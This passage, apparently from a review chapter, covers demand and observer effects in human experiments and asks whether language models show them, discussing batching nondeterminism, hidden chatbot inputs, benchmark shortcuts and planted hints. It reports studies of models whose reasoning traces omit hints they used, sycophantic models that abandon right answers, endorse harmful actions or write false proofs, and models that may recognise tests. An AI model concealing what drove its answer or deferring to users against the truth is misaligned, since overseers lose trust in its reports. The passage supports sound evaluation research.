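| One cent per 100 points | 1,800 | 1,970 |

The researchers estimated the smallest effect that pay could have had by comparing paid people they had pushed to slack off with unpaid people they had pushed to work hard. The paid group still scored about 180 points more. The opposite comparison gave the largest possible effect, about 950 points, and the estimate without any pushing was 541. A wish to please the researchers could therefore have distorted the size of the effect, but it is unlikely to have created it.

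The method needs two assumptions. The first is that most people go along with a push instead of defying it. De Quidt and colleagues tested this by giving 999 people the same task twice, with a strong push the second time. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% did not change and only 5% did the opposite. The second assumption is that people learn more about what the researcher wants from the push than from the experiment itself. Nobody can check this directly, because *a* cannot be observed. For a rough guide, the researchers looked at five earlier studies of giving that had varied how anonymous the givers were or whether a white foreigner was present. These changes reduced giving by about 21% on average, compared with 17% for the weak pushes and 42% for the strong ones. In two of the studies, giving fell about as much as it did under the strong pushes, so the weak pushes may be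 too weak for some experiments.

Across 11 tasks, the two groups differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations with weak pushes and about 0.6 with strong ones. De Quidt and colleagues concluded that demand effects in typical experiments are probably modest. However, the bounds account only for participants' wish to please the researchers. If people also give more because they know researchers will see their choices, both ends of the range rise, and unobserved giving could be below that range.

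### When people know the hypothesis

Mummolo and Peterson tested whether demand effects distort online surveys. They repeated five well-known experiments with more than 12,000 respondents in all, and told some of them the hypothesis beforehand. In one experiment, people read about a welfare recipient who was either injured at work or fit but unwilling to look for a job, and then gave their views on restricting welfare. The researchers tested whether the description had a larger effect on people who knew the hypothesis.

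Telling people the hypothesis made them more likely to identify it later, by 19 percentage points in one experiment about news sources. But it did not reliably make the results fit the hypothesis better. In some versions the researchers told people to expect the opposite result, which made no reliable difference either.

Mummolo and Peterson then offered some respondents an extra 25 cents if their answers supported the hypothesis. In an experiment on whether people are less willing to attack a democracy than another kind of state, this increased the effect by 14 percentage points among workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. It had no detectable effect among respondents from a commercial survey company. Mummolo and Peterson concluded that most respondents are unable to produce demand effects. The Mechanical Turk result suggests that at least some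 workers were able to, but did not try without the extra payment.

*Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) reports a less reassuring explanation from a researcher named Sood, that demand effects are missing only because respondents barely read the questions. Mummolo and Peterson also found signs of this. Many people could not identify a hypothesis they had read a few minutes earlier. If Sood is right, their result may not apply to a student sitting across a desk from an experimenter. But inattention cannot be the whole explanation. About 90% of de Quidt and colleagues' Mechanical Turk workers passed a test of whether they were reading carefully, and the weak pushes still had only small effects on them.

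In a more recent review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that demand effects probably have a limited impact and that good design is normally enough to deal with them. They say bounding methods work well where doubts remain.

### Noticing, guessing and changing

A person can notice that someone is observing her, guess what the observer wants and change what she does. Each of these needs its own test, but researchers often treat evidence of one as evidence of the next.

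Hospital staff notice auditors. In interviews for *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs*, one member of an infection control team described a nurse getting up to warn colleagues in another room that observers had arrived. Some hospitals used students as auditors because the staff did not know them, but the staff soon worked out who they were. The evidence that staff washed their hands more often comes from the dispenser counts, not from these accounts, since a nurse who spots an auditor might be too busy to care or might already wash her hands every time.

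People can also notice that they are being watched without guessing why. Pfungst's laboratory volunteers knew he was watching them, but none worked out that he was looking at their head movements, and they kept making these movements.

People who correctly guess what researchers hope to find do not necessarily change their behaviour, as Mummolo and Peterson found. De Quidt and colleagues asked participants what they thought the researchers hoped to find. Weak and strong pushes to act a certain way changed these beliefs by similar amounts, but the strong pushes changed behaviour more than four times as much. Participants' beliefs about the researchers' wishes were therefore a poor guide to how far they would go to satisfy them. Some people may want to help but be unable to. A patient with dementia, for example, cannot choose to remember more words. Language models may likewise recognise a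 test without behaving differently in it.

A change in behaviour also doesn't prove that anyone guessed the purpose of a study. The dementia patients may have improved through practice, and a questionnaire can change people's plans by giving them something new to think about. Researchers have to ask subjects what they guessed, but the question can itself suggest the purpose. Mummolo and Peterson therefore asked after each experiment, using a list of six or seven possible hypotheses. About a third of the people who had received no information chose the right one. Someone picking at random would be right about 15% of the time, so perhaps only a fifth had worked it out.

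## The argument that generative models have no observer effects

Holtzman and colleagues argue that generative models have no observer effects, starting from differences between models and people. For example, nobody can give a person exactly the same test twice, because she remembers the first, but a language model with fixed weights has no memory of earlier tests.

### The 2023 argument

Holtzman and colleagues compare generative models with other complex systems, such as brains and cities, whose overall behaviour is hard to predict from that of their parts. Researchers know exactly what each simulated neuron in a model does, yet they often can't predict what the model will write. But the paper lists five ways in which models are easier to study than those other systems.

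First, a researcher can save all of a model's weights and activations. Second, she knows the rules that turn one state into the next, because the program consists of them. She would not learn these rules from a complete record alone, just as someone could save every frame of a video game and still struggle to work out its rules. Third, she can repeat a run exactly. If the program draws words at random, a second run may produce a different text, but she can check that each word had the same probability as before. Fourth, she can make changes to a copy of the model that would be unethical to make to a human brain.

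The fifth advantage is the absence of observer effects. A model computes its output only from its input, so a critic and an admirer who send it the same text should get the same answers, whatever they hope to find. A typed prompt does not carry the tone of voice through which Rosenthal's experimenters probably influenced their volunteers. A model that takes speech as input would receive the tone too, but an experimenter could save the recording and play it again.

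Holtzman and colleagues call this guarantee strong, but they add two caveats. First, experimenters still choose the inputs, so their expectations can influence which test items they select and how they word them. Second, some models are available only through a company's API (application programming interface), which lets other programs send prompts and receive answers. Researchers cannot inspect such a model's state or confirm that the company has made a change they asked for. The company may also alter the model between experiments, sometimes because of behaviour that earlier tests exposed. Holtzman and colleagues think this damages the fifth advantage more than any of the others. They conclude that researchers need open models, whose weights anyone can download.

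### Where the observer can still act

Let x stand for the whole input and Y for the output, or for some feature of it, such as whether the model refuses a request. The claim is then

P(Y | x, observer) = P(Y | x)

Once someone knows x, learning who is observing does not help her to predict Y. A test result, however, averages over all the inputs that the tester used:

P(Y | tested) = Σ P(x | tested) P(Y | x)

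The sum runs over every possible input. The model determines P(Y | x), the chance of a given output for each input, and the tester determines P(x | tested), how often each input occurs in the test. Ordinary users send a different mixture of inputs, so the model's average behaviour in a test can differ from its average behaviour in use, even if the claim holds for every input.

Suppose a developer measures how often a model refuses to explain how to make a poison. Test-like requests are one tidy sentence with no context, while ordinary requests ask for the same thing in the middle of a rambling conversation. The model refuses 90% of the test-like requests and 70% of the ordinary ones, so the refusal rate on a test containing only test-like requests is 90%. In use, only 5% of requests are test-like, so out of every 1,000 requests the model refuses 45 of the 50 test-like ones and 665 of the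 950 ordinary ones, or 71% overall. The observer effect is 19 percentage points, even though the model responds to each request in the same way whoever sends it.

The formula also suggests a remedy: a developer with a record of real requests can send the model a random sample of them, and the refusal rate should come out close to 71%. This recovers the average that would occur if no one were measuring, which studies of people usually can't do. The inputs are hard to get, because users' conversations are private and what people ask for changes over time.

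The claim is also true of Clever Hans, provided that x includes everything that reached his senses. Hans responded to a questioner's head movements, not to what the questioner knew. But nobody could record everything Hans saw in the courtyard, including movements of a fraction of a millimetre. He also learned from experience, so the same movement might not have the same effect a month later. With a model, an experimenter can save the exact prompt and send it to the same weights again. She still has to find out which words affect the output, since she can read a prompt without noticing the cue in it.

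### Reading activations without changing them

Software can copy an activation without changing the number that the network uses in its next calculation. Reading a memory chip can disturb what it stores, much as a voltmeter draws current from the circuit it measures. In the most common type of chip, each bit is a tiny electric charge, and reading the bit drains it. But the chip only has to distinguish a 0 from a 1, so it can write the same value back exactly. Copying also takes time, and a delay can hide a heisenbug that depends on timing. A neural network's result, however, does not depend on how long each step takes, as long as the program does the same arithmetic in the same order.

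Software does not always do the same arithmetic. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why some answers from its Claude models got worse in August and September 2025. One of the three faults, in a compiler, sometimes made the program discard the most probable next word. Whether the fault appeared depended on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools. A likely reason is that compilers merge neighbouring operations to save time. If a programmer inspects the number passed between two operations, the compiler may have to keep those operations separate, which can change the rounding.

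Copying a number that the program already stores is harmless, but code that makes the program store an extra number can change how it runs, just as the counters changed the speed of perlbench. Researchers can check for such changes by running a model with and without the recording code and comparing the outputs digit by digit. This comparison works because a model produces its output whether or not anyone saves the activations.

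### Why identical prompts can give different answers

Exact repetition is harder on a shared server than on a researcher's own machine. The difficulty starts with rounding. Computers store most of a network's numbers to a fixed number of significant digits, so a total can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. If computers kept three digits, 1,000 + 4 would round to 1,000, and adding another 4 would again give 1,000. Adding the two 4s first would give 8, and 1,000 + 8 would round to 1,010.

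A server processes many people's requests in batches to keep its processors busy. In a large batch, each processor core can add up one request's numbers from start to finish. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the program splits each sum between several cores and then combines the partial totals. The order of the additions, and hence the rounding, depends on how many other requests the server is handling. The difference in rounding is tiny and usually has no effect, but if two possible next words are nearly tied, it can change which one scores higher. Once a different word is added to the text, everything the model writes afterwards may change.

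*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the American AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, rejects many engineers' explanation that a model's answers vary because the cores of a graphics processor (GPU) run in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order. Repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time. A server that received the same set of requests twice would normally give the same answers. An individual user sees variation because the other requests, which she does not control, change.

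To measure the variation, Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, an open Chinese model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The program always took the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), but it produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. They split at the next token, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

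The researchers then changed the software so that it added up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. But a job on a smaller model that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one.

Queens is part of New York City, so both birthplaces are correct and a test of factual knowledge would not have registered the difference. Other differences do affect scores. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models in 12 set-ups that differed in GPU type, GPU count and batch size. For one small model that writes reasoning traces, accuracy on a set of problems from a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups. The set was small, and on a test of 500 problems the same model's standard deviation was only about 1 point.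 Long reasoning traces increase this variation because they give the texts more chances to diverge. The variation on the competition problems disappeared when the software calculated with 32 bits per number instead of 16.

In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran each text twice by itself and then once in a batch of 32. The two solo runs always agreed. Batching changed the most likely next token at 62 of 32,640 points, and at every one of these the top two candidates had almost equal scores. The effect also depended on the length of the text. In one model, batching had no effect on texts of 512 tokens, but at 384 tokens it changed the scores in batches of 8 and 16, though not in batches of 32. A researcher who tested only the longer texts would have concluded that her system was perfectly repeatable.

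A run done alone is not always repeatable either. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports a rerun on the same machine that matched the original exactly at only 30% of positions. It traces the problem to one routine in a widely used software library, and with that routine switched off, every rerun matched.

Engineers have since made repeatable answers much faster to produce. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that changing only the load on a server changed a model's answers to 33 out of 1,319 school maths problems. Their software removes the dependence on the batch and takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal. The repeatable modes already built into two popular serving programs took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. The Chinese company DeepSeek designed the calculations in one of its large open models to be independent of the batch from the start, with little loss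 of speed according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Image generators have the same problem, but according to *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), no equivalent fix is known to have been evaluated for them.

Holtzman and colleagues' claim still holds if x includes the batch. Xin and colleagues write a model's output as a function of the batch as well as the prompt, the weights and the hardware. But a user of a shared service cannot see or control the batch. Changes in the batch usually add noise rather than bias, because the load on a server is unrelated to what a tester hopes to find. Repeated runs should average most of this noise out. Batching could produce an observer effect if a developer tested a model in large batches and customers ran it one request at a time, though there is no reason to expect the shift to favour the developer's hypothesis.

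### Inputs that the tester cannot see

A chatbot's website may add hidden instructions, saved information about the user, or text from a web search to what the user types. Researchers mostly test models through the API, which leaves out much of this.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared the API with the chat websites for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They sent the same questions from nine benchmarks through both, within seconds of each other. They opened a new chat for every question, turned off memory, and turned off web search and other tools where the site allowed it. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, but the gap varied widely and reached 19 points for one version of ChatGPT on a test of common-sense reasoning. Results were also less consistent on the websites,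 where two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time, compared with 96.9% through the API.

The researchers tried to close the gap by adding publicly circulated text that they believed to be each company's hidden instructions to the API prompts. This made the API about as inconsistent as the websites but hardly changed the difference in accuracy. They could not confirm that the API and the websites used the same model, so the cause could be hidden text, different settings or different weights.

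Another fault that Anthropic described misrouted some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. The fault affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. A researcher testing the model during that hour could not have seen which of her questions had been misrouted.

These findings are consistent with P(Y | x, observer) = P(Y | x). They show that a tester who controls only the text she types does not control all of x. If she tests through the API and the public uses the website, P(x | tested) differs from the distribution of x in ordinary use, even if they type the same words.

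### Memory across conversations

Many chat services save facts about a user and insert them into later prompts. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, asked 800 people to paste 13 questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. They put the same questions to the same models through the API, with no history. When the question was which companies to recommend, Tesla appeared in 93% of the API answers and 35% of the answers from people's own accounts.

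This comparison cannot isolate the effect of memory, because the websites differ from the API in other ways. The researchers therefore used the API to simulate ten users, adding either past conversations or a short personal profile to each prompt. Scores on a test of general knowledge varied more between these simulated users than between repeated runs without history.

Memory also undermines the assumption that one trial does not affect the next, which Holland called causal transience. If a tester asks 100 questions in an account with memory turned on, the fiftieth answer may depend on the 49 questions before it. She can turn memory off, as Wang and Baumann's team did, but then she is testing a different system from the one many people use. If she controls the software, a better option is to save the memory file and restore it before each question. Every trial then starts from the same realistic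 history, which nobody can arrange with a person.

### Tools and changing surroundings

An AI agent is a model that can use tools, for example to search the web, run programs or edit files. Each result becomes part of the input for the next step. If x₁ is the first prompt, y₁ the model's first action and o₁ the tool's reply, then

x₂ = (x₁, y₁, o₁)

and so on until the task is finished. The experimenter can fix x₁, but later inputs depend on what the model does and on how its surroundings respond. A web page may have changed since yesterday, or one slightly different search term may bring up a different page and send the agent down another path. The equation for P(Y | x) can hold at every step while two runs from the same prompt end in different places.

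In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts by agents to fix bugs in real software. Scores from a single run through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Some of this variation remained even when the model always chose the most likely token. They warn that a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may be noise.

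Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the set-up of the machines an agent is tested on can also change its scores on coding benchmarks by several points. Unlike server load, this can easily become a bias. If a developer tests an agent on more powerful machines than its customers own, every run may overstate how well the agent will do for them.

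Testers can hold much of an agent's input constant by controlling its surroundings. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends erasing and rebuilding the agent's files and databases before every trial. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) recommends keeping a complete log of what the agent sent to each tool and what came back, which at least lets researchers see where two runs diverged. The benchmark in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) replaces the web with simulated sites, where the same action in the same situation always leads to the same page. With an open model and software whose results do not depend on the batch, an experimenter could then repeat a whole run exactly. But a simulated shop full of invented customers is itself a test-like input, so a model may behave differently there than in a real shop, particularly if it can recognise the simulation as a test.

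## Cues in test items and in the wording of prompts

A model with fixed weights responds the same way to the same input no matter who sends it, so a tester can influence the result only through the input. Test makers may leave cues in the items, as laboratory staff did in the urine samples used to train disease-detecting dogs. A person typing a question may also reveal the answer she expects, as Hans's questioners did by moving their heads.

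### Pictures of horses

One well-known case involves a program that seemed to recognise horses. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, studied an image classifier, which sorts pictures into categories such as "horse" and "car". It had learned from a standard collection of 9,963 photographs and scored well on horses. To see what it relied on, the researchers divided its output f(x) for a picture x among the picture's d pixels:

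R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x)

Each R is one pixel's share of the output, and colouring the pixels by their shares gives a heat map. For some horse pictures, the map was brightest in the lower left corner, over a line of text naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag like this. Nobody had noticed, because people rarely look through thousands of training pictures.

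The researchers then changed the pictures to test what the heat map suggested. Cutting out the tag made the classifier much less likely to answer "horse", and adding a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed its answer from "car" to "horse". A neural network trained on the same collection also scored well, so the scores could not show how differently the two programs worked. The network's heat map highlighted the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly affected its output.

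The neural network also relied partly on a shortcut to recognise aeroplanes. Software had padded the edges of the pictures to make them square, and in aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's answers.

### Solving half a problem

Language tests had similar flaws. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves the matter open. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to decide this.

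Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses without their premises. It correctly answered 67% of a large test set called SNLI, whereas always choosing the most common answer would have scored 34%. On MultiNLI, a more varied set, it scored about 53%, against 35% for the most common answer. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) examined ten such sets and found that a model given only the hypothesis clearly beat the most common answer in six.

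The cues came from the way people wrote the items. Online workers read a premise, such as a photograph's caption, and wrote one sentence that was true, one that might be true and one that was false. Many took shortcuts. They wrote false sentences by using words like "nobody" or by saying that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. They often wrote true sentences by replacing a detail with something vaguer, such as "animal" for "dog". The instructions may have encouraged this, because their example of a true sentence about two dogs running through a field was "There are animals outdoors."

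Researchers call this kind of test a partial-input check. They hide something the task requires, such as the premise, but leave whatever might be acting as a cue, and see whether the score stays above chance. Pfungst did the opposite when he put blinders on Hans, which hid the suspected cue and left the question.

A test can pass the partial-input check and still contain cues. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrates this with code words. Suppose every premise contains A, C or E and every hypothesis contains B, D or F. The answer is "true" when A appears with B, "false" when A appears with F and "open" when A appears with D. The other pairs are arranged in the same way, so each code word appears equally often with each answer. A classifier given only one sentence can't use its code word to predict the answer, but a model given both sentences can get every answer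 right without understanding either.

### Multiple choice without the question

Newer benchmarks have the same problem. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, tried to predict the answers to 19 benchmarks with classifiers far too simple to reason. Most of these classifiers only counted single words and pairs of neighbouring words, and others used measures of how readable the text was. Because the benchmarks offered different numbers of options, the researchers scored each classifier with Cohen's kappa:

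κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the proportion of correct predictions and P_e is the proportion expected from guessing. A classifier that is right 80% of the time on a two-option test has a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.6. Guessing gives about 0, and the researchers counted anything above 0.2 as detectable. Nine of the 19 benchmarks were above 0.2, and two of them, on corporate lobbying and spatial reasoning, were above 0.6.

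In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the right answer from the options alone, without the question. They then tested it the same way on other items.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 39% |
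| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 10% | 41% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |

Language models may be making the problem worse. The makers of MMLU-Pro used one to write extra wrong options, raising the number of options from four to ten. That should have made guessing harder, but the trained model's score went up slightly. Cleaning up a test can also fail. The trained model scored 87% on a benchmark called HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag, a version from which other researchers had removed flawed items.

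Some models do well on multiple-choice tests without seeing the questions, even when they haven't been trained on the options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the options from three benchmarks, and all of them beat chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on a test of school science. One item asked which object would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer got the item right without the question.

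Balepur and colleagues argue that this kind of success isn't always a flaw. In many reasoning traces, the model ruled out false statements or inferred the question, which takes some knowledge of the subject. When a model guessed the question before choosing an option in the science test, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time if it chose the right option and 9% of the time if it chose the wrong one. The researchers could not rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in training.

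Answer options also affect scores when the model can see the question. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave 12 models 2,576 medical exam questions with and without the options. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when the models had to write their own answers. Shortcuts can't account for all of this drop, because recalling a diagnosis is harder than recognising it in a list, and some exam questions have no single answer without the options. But doctors don't get a list of possible diagnoses with each patient, so the lower figure is probably closer to what they would want to know about a model.

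Researchers can test for cues in benchmarks with pictures by hiding the pictures. According to *MMGist* (2026), five models answered 66.7% of a set of questions about diagrams without seeing the diagrams, and 51.2% of MMMU, a test of university-level knowledge. Some of these answers may have come from knowledge instead of cues. To separate the two, researchers can train a model on part of a test's text and see whether its score improves on the rest, as *Benchmark Designers Should “Train on the Test Set”* (2025) describes. Training helped little on MMMU but added 17.9 percentage points on a test of spatial reasoning with questions generated from templates. The wording of the second test therefore had patterns that a model could learn.

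### A shortcut that models may not take

A partial-input check can show that a shortcut exists, but not that a particular model uses it. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) points out that a model trained on half of each item is a different model from one trained on the whole. The model trained on whole items may still use all of each item, even when half would be enough to guess the answer.

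Higher scores on items with strong cues are only weak evidence that a model uses those cues, because the items may also be easier for other reasons. Gururangan and colleagues found that the best of three leading models correctly answered 93% of the SNLI items that their simple classifier had solved, but only 73% of the others. In a similar comparison of 44 language models, Pacchiardi and colleagues found moderate evidence that models from OpenAI, Meta and two other companies did better on items whose answers could be predicted from word counts, but they called their findings inconclusive.

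Changing an item is a better test, as it was with the Ferrari. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) rewrote the context in 600 items to change the right answer, but left the part with the suspected cue alone. A model relying on the cue would still give the old answer, but the model they tested gave the new one 75 to 90% of the time for seven of the eight kinds of change. When the right answer changed from "open" to "true", it gave the new answer only 42% of the time, so the cues probably still had some influence.

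In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) found that current models apparently did not use an obvious shortcut in a safety benchmark. The benchmark pairs requests with photographs and asks whether the situation is safe. For example, a user asks how to photograph moving trains, and the picture shows either a rail yard from above or the view of someone on the track. The benchmark's makers took the safe pictures from one collection and the unsafe ones from the web, where pictures tended to be larger. A rule that called a picture unsafe if its longer side exceeded 640 pixels was right 82.3% of the time. Of seven commercial models, only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 88.4%.

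Barrios and Barrios then selected 88 pairs of pictures that matched in size, which reduced the rule's score to 50%. If the models had been relying on size, their scores should have fallen too. Opus 5.5 scored 92%, and the largest drop among the seven models was about 3 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance in such a small set. The models also did not do clearly worse on the 212 pictures that the rule got wrong. The original benchmark was still faulty, because a score of 80% on it was no evidence that a model had understood the scene.

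### The user who knows the answer

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argues that people who talk to language models can repeat the mistake of Hans's questioners. A user asks for a plan, receives one that won't work, and keeps objecting until the model produces a good one. Kambhampati says the model may only be guessing while the user, who can tell a good plan from a bad one, steers it to the answer without meaning to, in which case the user deserves the credit.

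The user could be helping in two ways. Her objections may contain information about the answer, and she picks the best of several attempts by stopping at the right moment. Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) separated these effects in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*. They replaced the user with a program that checked GPT-4's solutions to a puzzle about colouring connected points so that no two neighbours match. The program's feedback improved the results, but the content of the criticism, and even its correctness, hardly mattered. Most of the improvement came from giving GPT-4 more attempts and having the program recognise a correct one, much as Hans's questioners contributed mainly by stopping him at the right moment.

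How much stopping can achieve depends on how often the model is right by itself. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that is right one time in five will succeed within ten attempts about 89% of the time. On a question with four options, a user who says "no" to each wrong answer will get the right one by the fourth attempt, even if the model is only guessing. But if the chance of success is one in a million, ten attempts raise it only to about one in 100,000. Kambhampati's argument is therefore strongest for short answers and puzzles with few plausible solutions, and weak for a proof several pages long, which a model has almost no chance of producing by luck.

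Mathematicians can also take the knowledgeable user out of the process by writing proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each line. The checker is programmed with the rules of logic but is not given a proof to expect. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean to solve three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. People translated the problems into Lean, but AlphaProof had to find the solutions. Kambhampati himself recommends pairing language models with reliable checking programs, though he would credit the result to the pair, not to the model alone.

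In 2026 AI proved results that mathematicians had tried for decades to prove. No user could have steered a model to these proofs by recognising the right answer, because nobody knew it. Experts may still have helped by choosing promising problems or rejecting weak approaches, and asking for a proof of a statement suggests that it is true. These results rule out Kambhampati's argument as a general explanation of what models can do. The argument is still a good reason to distrust a conversation in which the user knew the answer and decided when to stop.

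### Planting a hint

Researchers can also give a model a cue on purpose. They ask a question once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model answers B without the hint and C with it, the hint probably changed its answer. Because answers vary from run to run, researchers also need to estimate how often the model switches answers without a hint. They then read the reasoning trace to see whether it mentions the hint.

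Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) added cues to earlier models' prompts in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt's worked examples so that the right answer was always A. In another, the user suggested an answer, and wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of reasoning tasks. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported biased answers, and only one mentioned the cue.

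In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on models trained to reason before answering. They used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's formatting data. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning trace mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the omissions were not due to a lack of space.

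How often a model mentions a cue depends on the cue and on how researchers count mentions. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that R1 described the cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without R1's reasoning training. Balepur and colleagues planted cues among answer options, for example by duplicating some options, and found that the reasoning traces revealed the cues. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) studied how superficial cues affect models that grade other models' answers, and found clear differences between the models tested.

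Whether a trace reveals the use of a hint also depends on how hard the hint is to use. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, reported that when models had to work through several steps to use a hint, their traces almost always showed them using it. A model can copy a professor's answer without writing anything about it, but it may need to write down a long calculation to finish it. The absence of a simple cue from a trace is therefore weak evidence that the cue had no effect. Comparing answers with and without the hint is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on what the trace contains.

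### Agreeing with the user

The remark about the professor works partly because models tend to agree with views stated in the prompt. Researchers call this sycophancy when the view is the user's. It resembles the demand effects that psychologists find in people, though a model may agree because its training rewarded agreeable answers rather than out of a wish to please.

In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked three leading chatbots mathematical and medical questions and then disputed their answers. The chatbots changed their answers in 58% of cases, going from wrong to right in 44% of all cases and from right to wrong in 15%. A user who disputed only wrong answers would see only the improvements, as Kambhampati's argument predicts. She would have to dispute some right answers too to discover that the model was following her objections.

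*BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) tested sycophancy in harder mathematics by altering competition problems to make the statements false, then asking models to prove them. GPT-5, the best model tested, went along with the false statement and produced a supposed proof 29% of the time. A Lean checker would have rejected all of these proofs, but a user who believed the statement might have accepted them.

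Requests for personal advice often have no right answer to check a response against. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often. Some of the users had described deceiving or harming someone. Companies have since replaced these models, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

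### Irrelevant words that add up

A prompt can also influence an answer without containing any opinion or hint. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) put unrelated material before a question, such as a list of animals or a short story about a walk. Changing one animal, or rewording one sentence without changing its meaning, usually had only a slight effect on the answer. But the effects roughly added up, and by combining many changes that favored the same answer, the researchers could almost guarantee that answer.

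In one case, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered "no" to a moral question 94% of the time after the original story, but "yes" more than 99% of the time after a reworded version with the same meaning. The method also worked on several commercial models that reason before answering. Wording chosen for one model often shifted other models' answers in the same direction, although less reliably.

A tester is unlikely to write such an extreme prompt by accident. For models that answered without reasoning first, the gap between the two most extreme prompts was about ten times the standard deviation among random ones. The greater danger is that a tester rewrites a prompt many times and keeps the version that gives the answer she expected. She may think she is making the question clearer when she is selecting wording that favours her hypothesis. A reader who sees only the final prompt would find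 nothing wrong with it.

### Keeping the answer out of the prompt

Shuffling the answer options removes cues from their order. In *HANS, are you clever?*, Ranaldi and Zanzotto (2023) moved the right option to the first or last place in four benchmarks. On a set of science questions, the accuracy of Alpaca, an early model, rose from 36.2% to 47.9% when the right option came first and fell to 27.0% when it came last. The effects were in the same direction but smaller for Llama 2, a stronger model. Shuffling spreads this bias evenly over the items, but it doesn't remove cues in the content of the options, such as a car engine in a list of kitchen equipment.

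Test makers can remove cues in the answer options by hiding the options. Chandak and colleagues had models write their own answers, then asked another model whether each one matched a reference answer. On a set of mathematics problems, they measured how well different ways of marking agreed with a reliable checking program. On their scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.97 for answer matching, even when a small model did the matching, but only 0.26 for multiple choice, mostly because multiple choice gave credit to models that could not produce the answer. A less drastic remedy is to let the model reason before it sees the options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) found that multiple choice remained a good guide to performance in that case.

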